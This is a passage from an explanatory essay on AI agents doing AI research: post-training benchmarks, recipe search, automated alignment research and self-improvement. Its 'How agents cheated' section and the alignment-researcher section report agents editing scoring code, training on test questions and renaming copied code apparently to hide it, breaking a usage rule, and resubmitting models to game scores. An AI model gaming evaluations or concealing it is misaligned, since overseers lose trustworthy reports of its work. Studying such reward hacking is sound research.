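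General models are good at writing such programs. Claude wrote the rules of Go for AutoGo and the search for Sable, and Jang told Dwarkesh that when he asked Claude 4.6 for a tree search, it chose a very reasonable data structure. Once the code runs, it can label millions of positions without calling the general model again. The labels then depend on whether the code is correct, not on how well the general model plays. Jang mentioned a recent bug in his own code involving surrounded stones at the end of a game. A scoring bug of this kind acts like Yi and colleagues' biased filter, because the student learns to win under the wrong rules while its self-play results look fine.

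An agent that has Stockfish or KataGo label its positions can reach at most Grade 2 on the four-grade scale, however good its student becomes. An agent that gets every label from its own simulator and search can still reach Grade 3.

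## Agents that post-train language models

Many useful tasks, such as answering medical questions or operating software, have no simulator that can produce millions of correct answers. For these tasks, an agent usually starts from a base language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text but can only continue the text it is given. Post-training is the further training that makes a base model follow instructions or do a particular task well. AI companies employ large teams to do this, so an agent that did it equally well would take over part of the work of building AI models.

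### Ten hours, one chip and no starter code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of whether agents can post-train language models. An agent receives a base model, a target test, internet access and an Nvidia H100 GPU for ten hours. It gets no code, training data or suggested settings, and nobody answers its questions. It has to find or write the data, choose a method, run the training and submit a model.

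The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The last part of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The makers have also released their own post-trained versions, which serve as the standard to beat. Four models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The percentages below are averages over the four models.

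| Test | Task | Base models | Makers' versions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 29.2% | 0.227 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 8.5% | 36.2% | 0.225 |
| HealthBench, easier part | Conversations about health | 9.5% | 43.3% | 0.184 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 12.8% | 71.5% | 0.106 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 20.4% | 87.0% | 0.094 |
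| ArenaHard, writing part | Creative writing | 1.3% | 70.2% | 0.090 |
| BFCL | Function calling: turning a request into a correct command for a piece of software | 1.5% | 85.0% | 0.075 |

The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of test i is

w_i = 1 / (makers_i − base_i)

divided by the sum of all seven, so that the weights add up to 1. Closing the whole gap between the base models and the makers' versions therefore earns the same credit on every test. On AIME the gap is 27.5 points, and 27.5 × 0.227 is about 6.2. On BFCL it is 83.5 points, and 83.5 × 0.075 is also about 6.2 once the weights are less rounded. Overall, the base models score 7.5% and the makers' versions 51.1%, so

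share of the gap closed = (score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

This is the same kind of measure as the "performance gap recovered" that Burns and colleagues used for students of weak teachers.

After each run, another language model reads the agent's code to check whether the agent cheated by training on the test questions or by using a model other than the one supplied. If it finds cheating, the run gets the score of the original base model.

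### One run from start to finish

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python programs. Opus first tested the base model on 20 HumanEval problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It also wrote a filter that checked for more than 70 HumanEval function names and removed any exercise containing one.

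Opus started training on all 203,178 examples, for two passes. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, training was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The command then timed out. With just under four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and one pass, and training finished. The evaluation then crashed because Gemma 3 also handles images and the trained model lacked a configuration file for them. Opus diagnosed the problem and downloaded the file, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes remaining, Opus trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%.

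The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees, plus less than $30 for the GPU. Opus debugged well but planned badly. It lost more than half of its time to the first training run, whose length it could have estimated within minutes. Jang had seen the same pattern in his Go project.

### What the agents achieved by March 2026

The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% overall, closing 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. *PostTrainBench*'s later conference version reports a best score of 27.9%.

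Part of this improvement is easy to get, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. On GPQA, for example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5%, while random guessing would get 25%. Rank and colleagues found that the base models scored 18.1% without any training if the prompt included a few worked examples. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

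Outside function calling, ten hours of training by Opus 4.6, the best agent, achieved no more than adding worked examples to the base models' prompts. Function calling contributes 5.7 points to Opus 4.6's score of 23.2, and the other six tests contribute about 17.5. Those six tests contribute 18.0 points to the score of the base models with worked examples.

The agents also tried few methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort adjusting the data and settings. Only the Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks. Most agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

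The software around the model also mattered a lot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, but 7.7% in the open-source tool OpenCode, about the same as with no training.

### Three wins over the makers

In three cases, an agent's model beat the version that the base model's own maker had released.

| Base model | Test | Agent's model | Maker's version |
|---|---|---|---|
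| Gemma-3-4B | Function calling (BFCL) | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Function calling (BFCL) | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Science questions (GPQA) | 33% | 31% |

Expert teams made the companies' models, and post-training at such companies takes thousands of GPU-hours, compared with ten for the agent. The smaller win over Hugging Face's SmolLM3 may be stronger evidence of the agent's ability than the larger win over Google's model, because Hugging Face had specifically trained SmolLM3 to use tools.

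The GPQA win is much less convincing, although Rank and colleagues call it substantial. The test has 448 questions, so the lead of two percentage points is about nine questions, which chance alone could easily produce. The winning score is also the best of many attempts by many agents.

The 89% is also open to doubt because it came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which the judge caught training on BFCL's test questions with three of the four base models. A flagged run would have received the base model's score, so the 89% must have passed the check, but the judge can make mistakes. Later results make the win more credible. In the scores collected in *TrainExplorer* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4% on function calling across all four base models, compared with 85.0% for the makers' versions.

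In all three wins, a specialist beat a generalist. Google released one version of Gemma-3-4B to chat, reason, write code and refuse dangerous requests in many languages. The agent's version only had to do well on one test. It may have become worse at everything else, but PostTrainBench doesn't measure that. Even an overall tie at 51.1% would mean that it took 28 specialised models to match four general ones.

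For a user who only needs function calling, however, the narrow model is the better choice, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*. He expects that within two years AI models will be able to take an objective, find an open model and improve it for that purpose by themselves.

The function-calling wins are probably Grade 2 on the four-grade scale, because the agents often trained on public data sets such as glaive-function-calling, which consist largely of answers written by other language models. Training on these answers amounts to distillation from systems already good at the task. Otherwise the wins would qualify for Grade 3, since the agents chose the method and ran everything without correction.

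### How agents cheated

Reward hacking was common from the start. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the scoring software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded the model maker's finished version instead of training the base model. In response, Rank and colleagues made the rules stricter and added the judge.

The judge still flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. Some had loaded the test as training data. Others had copied test questions into their scripts and labelled them synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, submitted Alibaba's official Qwen3-1.7B after all its own training attempts had produced garbage.

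Some violations look more like carelessness or forgetting. BFCL's test questions are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often treated them as training data. In another run, the same agent was allowed to use an OpenAI account only for scoring. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it was not allowed to use the account to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

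They also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, but the evidence is thin. They base this on Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. Opus 4.6 also had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, two weaker models that cheated, so comparing total flags overstates its cheating relative to theirs.

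The audits affect the rankings because every flagged run receives the base model's score. A low score on PostTrainBench can therefore mean either that an agent trained its models badly or that it cheated. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on BFCL and came fifth overall with 19.7%. If its flagged runs had counted and raised its BFCL average to 85%, its overall score would have been 23.7%, ahead of Opus 4.6. The audits also lowered Opus 4.6's score. Eight of its 12 flags were for HumanEval, where it averaged 24.7%, compared with 42.4% for the usually weaker Sonnet 4.6.

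A judge that reads code has more trouble detecting when an agent tunes its model to the test. During the ten hours, agents may run the test as often as they like and see which questions their model gets wrong. Opus 4.6 went through its model's failures on BFCL one by one and wrote training examples aimed at them. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. But the rules allow an agent to train ten models and submit the one with the best test score, which is a milder form of tuning to the test. A final test on questions the agent had never seen would show how much of the gain came from such tuning.

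### Giving the agent a workflow

Two projects tried to improve the agents' results by organising their work. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the practices of experienced engineers into tools and rules. The agent has to check its data before training, use one fixed training program, do a small trial before a full run and log every experiment. After each round, it reviews 15 randomly chosen test answers from the model and decides whether each failure comes from the data, the training or the way the model is being run.

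GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 26.9% with AutoTrainess and 23.2% without it, a gain that is hard to distinguish from noise. Rank and colleagues had measured 20.2% for much the same agent, on a faster chip than Yu and colleagues used. That 3.0-point difference between measurements is almost as large as the 3.7 points gained with AutoTrainess. Well over half of the gain came from one base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the result for Gemma got slightly worse. The evidence is better for a weaker agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode, which improved from 12.1% to 19.6%.

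Yu and colleagues then removed one part at a time and repeated the runs with Qwen3-4B.

| Version of AutoTrainess | Score with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Complete | 32.6% |
| Without the data rules | 29.1% |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1% |
| Without the evaluation rules | 24.0% |
| Without the fixed training program | 20.2% |
| None of it | 26.7% |

Three of the four incomplete versions of the workflow did worse than no workflow. The parts may depend on each other, since the fixed training program also determines where finished models are saved, and evaluation commands failed more often without it. Some of the pattern may also be due to chance, because these scores cover only one base model.

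The workflow seems to have increased the number of attempts but not their success rate. With the workflow, the agent trained and tested a model 111 times and kept 7 improvements. Without it, the agent did so 86 times and kept 5, so the success rate was about 6% in both cases.

*TrainExplorer* deals with a different weakness, agents' tendency to stick with their first idea. Before training starts, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists possible strategies. Three other agents then work in a loop, where one proposes a change, one carries it out and one analyses the result. Each round changes only one part of the pipeline, so the agents can tell what caused a change in the score. Wu used the same principle to find out which of KataGo's techniques mattered.

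Running on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 31.7%. About 45% of the difference comes from the function-calling test, and the rest is spread over all the other tests. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a separate test with Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8%. It scored 32.5% without the planning step and 34.2% when each round could change several things at once.

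Jang had complained that Claude rarely questioned whether a line of experiments was worth pursuing. TrainExplorer's results suggest that a better procedure can partly make up for this weakness without a better model. But the researchers did part of the work by choosing the papers in the library, whose seven subject areas match the seven tests.

Both systems also give the agent results on individual test questions. AutoTrainess shows it a sample of answers beside the correct ones, and TrainExplorer compares its models' behaviour question by question. This is close to what Rank and colleagues counted as contamination when Opus 4.6 did it on its own initiative. AutoTrainess tells the agent to remove leaked test data from its training set, but the agent can still aim new training examples at the questions its model got wrong. Some of the gains may therefore disappear on new questions.

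### How close agents have come to the makers

Rank and colleagues planned to keep revising PostTrainBench, so scores from different dates are comparable only if they come from the same version. The scores collected in *TrainExplorer* use the same base models, tests, weights and reference points (7.5% and 51.1%) as the original.

| Agent | Overall score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% | 36% |
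| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% |

The remaining gap varies by task. GPT-5.6 Sol surpassed the makers on function calling and closed 87% of the gap on HumanEval, but only 36% in creative writing and 21% in competition mathematics. Rank and colleagues thought that formatting and simple fine-tuning would be enough for the early gains, but that matching the makers would probably take reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

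Higher scores appeared in August 2026. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that Locus, a system from the company Intology that runs on Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7%, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 without Locus. The PostTrainBench team verified the Locus result, which also went through strict checks for contamination and cheating. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 41.8% without Locus. A better model can therefore provide most of the gain from a good workflow, and a workflow tuned to today's models may soon be less useful.

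These results came sooner than the early trend implied. Scores rose 13.3 points in roughly six months between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and at that rate agents would have matched the makers in early 2027. A prediction of parity by September 2026, which would have required twice that rate, seems to have narrowly failed, at least under the ten-hour limit, because Locus was 6.4 points short in August and *TrainExplorer* still describes a wide gap in November.

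According to Intology, the agent Locus has beaten Alibaba's official version of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the four base models, when given a larger computing budget. Alibaba's version, which scores 49.4% overall in Yu and colleagues' comparison, is a single model that handles all seven tests, while Locus's result combines separate models trained for them.

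## Searching for better training recipes

An agent on PostTrainBench had ten hours, enough for only a few full training runs, so it could do little trial and error. If a run takes five minutes, an agent can try hundreds of changes to a training pipeline and keep the ones that raise a measured score. This method, called recipe search, requires less judgement than planning a long project because a bad idea wastes only one short run.

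### The loop

Most versions of recipe search work roughly like this:

1. Run the current pipeline and record its score, s.
2. Have a general model propose a change to the code, the reward or the learning rule.
3. Train briefly with the change and record the new score, s′.
4. If s′ beats s by at least a margin m, keep the change and set s to s′. Otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

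The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the model's score improved and repeats this overnight. The score measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The person edits only a page of instructions for the agent, not the code.

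How much such a search finds depends first on how much computing each trial takes. One GPU can run at most 288 five-minute trials a day. The discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026) concerns a version with 16 GPUs, which reached the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time and so used twice as much computing. Its GPUs were a mix of H100s and faster H200s. A faster chip processes more text in five minutes, so the same code scores better on it, and a useless change tested on an H200 can seem to beat a baseline from an H100. The agent detected the difference and began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s.

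Models can test some ideas without a training run. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that models often tested a new optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes) on artificial data before using it in a real training run.

### How many of the winners are real

Two runs of the same code rarely give the same score. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, records attempts to train the model until it matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Karpathy ran one command seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and four of the seven runs beat GPT-2.

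Suppose an agent makes 700 changes that do nothing at all, and its test wrongly passes 5% of useless changes. About 35 will pass. A more realistic search contains some good ideas too. If 20 of the 700 changes really help and the test detects 80% of those, the numbers come out like this:

| Stage | Useful changes | Useless changes | Useless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 680 | 97% |
| Passed one test | 16 | 34 | 68% |
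| Passed a second, independent test | 13 | 2 | 12% |

Two-thirds of the 50 changes accepted after one test are useless. Testing all 50 again removes nearly all of the useless ones and uses only 7% more compute.

Even a 5% error rate takes some care to achieve. An agent that keeps anything with a higher score will accept about half of all useless changes, at least until a lucky run raises the baseline. For a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, each version needs about

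n = 12.4 × (σ / δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the size of the gain. A gain as large as the noise takes about 12 runs of each version, and one half as large takes about 50.

A lucky baseline causes the opposite error, because later changes have to beat a score that the pipeline doesn't normally reach. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked on the same task as autoresearch and reported seven improvements. One was a recalibration of the starting score to allow for noise, which doesn't improve the training.

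### Twenty changes that carried over

Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Chance alone would have produced 35 in the example above, so the count of 20 is weak evidence by itself. The changes also worked on a larger model, which is better evidence. The agent had searched with a nanochat model of depth 12, and when Karpathy applied its changes at depth 24, the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100s fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

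Karpathy also repeated this run. Five runs with the new recipe averaged 0.2690, up from 0.2571 for the seven earlier ones, although the new recipe used about 8% less text relative to the model's size. If both recipes are equally noisy, the difference is nearly four times its standard error, so the combined gain is real. Some of the individual changes may still be useless. If they all contributed equally to the 11%, each would account for about 0.6%, which would be very hard to detect in a single run. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports Karpathy's observation that the gains were additive, but the leaderboard shows only the combined result.

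Just before this, the record had fallen from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because a contributor found a better data set. That one change saved more than three times as much training time as the agent's 20 changes.

Some settings don't carry over to larger models. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text it processes before each update of the weights, at depth 12. At depth 26, doubling the batch size worked better and helped cut the training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76. An agent searching at depth 12 would probably have rejected the larger batch. Short trials have a similar weakness. A commenter in the autoresearch discussion pointed out that a change may speed up learning in the first five minutes but stop the model from improving later. Another commenter suggested fitting a curve to each run to estimate its final result.

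### Eureka's reward functions

*Eureka* (2023) applied the loop to simulated robots more than two years before autoresearch. A robot controller can learn by trial and error from a reward function, a piece of code that scores what the robot is doing at each moment. Experts find reward functions hard to write. For example, a robot rewarded for forward speed may learn to throw itself forward and fall over.

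In Eureka, the language model GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, and an ordinary learning algorithm trained a controller with each. GPT-4 then received the most successful reward function, along with a record of how its parts had behaved during training, and wrote new versions. Eureka chose the best controller using a separate measure of success at the task, because GPT-4 could write a reward that a controller could easily collect without doing the task well.

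Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on every task in the Isaac collection and on 15 of the 20 robot-hand tasks in the Dexterity collection. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the rewards did worse but still matched or beat the experts' on most Isaac tasks. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts', so GPT-4 was not just reproducing standard designs.

On the four-grade scale, Eureka is Grade 2, because people had set the learning method and GPT-4 chose only the rewards.

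### Google's tree search over programs

Autoresearch always builds on its best version so far, so it can get stuck when an idea needs several steps before it helps. Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) keeps earlier programs and can return to any of them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how ERA combines a language model with tree search. The model rewrites a program, and ERA runs the new version and scores it. A rule like the one in AlphaGo Zero then picks the next program to rewrite.

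One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells. Data from different laboratories vary for technical reasons, and the software has to remove this variation while preserving the real differences between cell types. ERA found 40 methods that scored higher than the best human-made method on a public leaderboard. The top one scored 14% higher and was a new combination of two existing methods, ComBat and BBKNN.

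ERA also wrote programs to forecast how many Americans would be in hospital with Covid-19. Fourteen of these programs beat the official ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combines forecasts from many research groups. However, ERA's forecasts were retrospective, while the groups in the ensemble had to commit to theirs before anyone knew the outcome. That is harder, even if the retrospective programs use only data available at the time.

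In both fields, a general model's software did better than specialists' software on a measure the specialists use themselves. Aygün and colleagues say that ERA reaches expert level when it explores and integrates research ideas from outside sources. Since people set up the search and supplied some of those ideas, I think a rating above Grade 2 would be generous.

### Nine Claude agents and two researchers

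Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a search with far more freedom. The search used the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, in which a strong student learns from a weak teacher's labels, and scored methods by the share of the performance gap they recovered. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had eight times as many weights as the teacher and had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

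Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they had a forum for sharing results and access to a server that scored their predictions. They recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

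*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the agents' methods. One scores each training example by how well the teacher's label fits the student's internal representation of the data, for instance by whether similar examples have the same label. It then trains the student only on the higher-scoring half. This recovered 0.75, and the paper gives it as an example of an idea that people might not have considered.

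The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. Another of their top methods recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues allowed new settings for these tests but no changes to the methods. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software gained only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method in that trial the most effective one, but the full report says it was one that had recovered 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried at that scale.

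The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies from different random starts and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed a single prediction and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. In coding, one agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the hacks they found, and the result in mathematics is good evidence that the best method didn't depend on hacks.

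Giving the agents different starting directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own answers, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. A fixed workflow made the results worse. Without the workflow, Claude tested an idea with little compute before committing to a full run, but with it, Claude went straight from plan to execution. This fits the earlier finding that AutoTrainess helped a weaker agent much more than a stronger one.

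This project comes closer to Grade 3 than any of the game projects, because the agents chose their methods and ran the experiments. But the agents beat a baseline that two people built in a week for the comparison, which is a much easier target than an established specialised system.

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), added more safeguards to the scoring. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional benchmark was kept hidden from them. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

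The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Some agents deliberately exploited this. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard.

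### AlphaEvolve and AlphaTensor

A general system can also surpass a specialised one without training a new specialised system. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used AlphaZero's method to train a network only to find ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. In 2025, a system built on general language models improved on one of AlphaTensor's results.

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers, and therefore for real numbers too.

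AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. Google's Gemini models rewrite some of the better ones, and an automatic evaluator scores the results, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. For matrix multiplication, people supplied the evaluator and a minimal skeleton of a program. AlphaEvolve turned the skeleton into a procedure that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Over 15 rewrites, it changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss, among other things. An agent changes the same parts when it improves a training recipe, but here the final product was an algorithm that people can check by algebra.

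The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when the method is applied to blocks within a larger matrix, and to blocks within those. With five levels, enough for a 1,024×1,024 matrix, it needs about 90% as many multiplications as Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90. The lower count therefore matters only for methods that can be nested. According to a footnote quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be used recursively.

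AlphaEvolve also found a way to run one of the matrix operations used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. That suggests the operation had taken up about 5% of the total.

### Tuning or research

Many engineers saw nothing new in autoresearch, because programs have long searched for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the batch size. One commenter in the autoresearch discussion wrote that most of the trend seemed to be reinventing this kind of tuning.

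Karpathy replied that an agent can change the code in any way and learns as it goes, though he conceded that without more specific instructions it seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a public contest for training small language models quickly. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time the agent also changed the network's design, and the changes that helped included a "smear gate" and a "backout" connection. Ordinary tuning software could not have added these, because they required new code. But both ideas had already appeared in the contest, so the agent had adapted them rather than invented them.

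Another commenter argued that Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses past trials to choose the next settings, would have found the vast majority of the agent's changes much faster. That seems right for numerical settings, though not for new code. A third commenter suggested giving the agent a tuning program so that it could concentrate on the design. Nobody in the discussion reported comparing Bayesian optimisation with the agent on the same computing budget. That comparison would show how much the language model adds.

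In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Shallow and moderate changes accounted for a factor of 21, which leaves about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Techniques taken from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, compared with 1.6 for ideas invented during the contest. An agent that could only tune the training recipe and borrow existing techniques could therefore have made most of this progress.

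The contest's inventions may matter more outside it. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used one of them, an optimiser called Muon, to train models thousands of times larger than the contest's.

### Training-speed contests

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce known speedrun records and found that they struggled even with detailed hints. By March 2026, agents shared credit with people for four new records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate but found them similar to recent records by people alone, though four cases are too few to show a difference. One agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

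A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser, the starting weights and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks of work on this track by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models used about 14,000 GPU-hours on roughly 10,000 runs. Claude got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

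People soon overtook the agents. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 later attempts by 18 models, and its percentages imply a human record of about 2,600 steps and a starting point of about 3,290.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
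| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap on its first day and as much again over the following week. Working for longer clearly helps, but some agents stop early. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the May experiment, Bakouch (2026) recalled that Claude kept stopping after nine or ten hours and saying it could not beat the record, which left it idle about a third of the time. These results are unlikely to be luck, because a record on this track has to hold up as the average of eight runs from different random starts.

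On the main track, the biggest recent gain came from a person. In October, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the network hints retrieved from short sequences of text. This one idea produced a sixfold gain, more than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The hints may help large models much less, but tuning would not have produced them. The same month, *Athanor* (2026), a project in which agents post-trained a language model from start to finish for about $12,000, identified the diversity of the agents' ideas as the clearest remaining limit.

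## When a general model trains itself

Building AutoGo didn't change Claude's weights. The Go program became strong enough to beat a KataGo network, but Claude was no better at building the next program. Most automated research has this limit, because the agent improves a small language model or a chess engine rather than itself. According to AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation*, the AI researcher Richard Socher calls improving a separate small model autoresearch, but doesn't count it as full recursive self-improvement, which would have to change the AI doing the research.

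Gains can feed back into the general model in three ways. The model can train on its own outputs, a narrow system can serve as a tool or judge in the model's training, or developers can use an improved training method for its successor.

### Tools, judges and recipes

A narrow system is useful in training if it can do something the general model can't. Stockfish helped to train Queen because it could recognise bad moves that the language model missed. A world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, could also help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Given what is on the screen and the next keystrokes, it predicts the exact text the terminal will show. An agent can practise on these predictions instead of a real computer, although it may learn tricks that work only because the predictions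 are wrong.

AlphaEvolve's faster matrix operation has already fed back into Gemini, cutting its training time by 1%. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested agents on a much wider range of work on training recipes. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks, from choosing training data to designing model architectures. Each task starts from a working baseline, and a hidden test measures how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the agent closes. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, no agent averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement isn't here yet.

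The pre-training figure may look worse than it is. On some tasks a perfect score means zero prediction error, which no language model can reach because text is never fully predictable. Cutting a small model's error from 3.3 to 3.1 would delight its developers, but that is only 6% of the distance to zero.

### Training on checked answers

A general model can train on its own outputs without building a new tool or a successor. In the simplest version, the model answers each question several times, a verifier checks the answers, and the model trains on the correct ones. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, keeping the model's written reasoning whenever the final answer was right. The model reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% when trained on the answers alone.

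If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, training on that attempt makes similar solutions more likely next time. But the model learns nothing from problems it always solves, or from problems it never solves, since those provide no successful attempts to train on. With a fixed set of problems, the method therefore tends to run out of useful material.

### Judging better than producing

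Without a verifier, the model has to mark its own answers. Its marking then works like Feng and colleagues' filter, keeping correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. If a share a of its answers is correct, the share of correct answers among those it keeps is

a′ = aφ / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ)

The difference a′ − a, called the generation-verification gap, measures how much more accurate the answers a model selects are than the answers it produces. If 40% of its answers are correct, and it keeps 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, a′ is 0.36 / 0.54, or 67%, and the gap is 27 percentage points. If the model accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones, φ equals ψ, the two cancel, and a′ equals a, so the model would be training on answers no more accurate than the ones it already gives.

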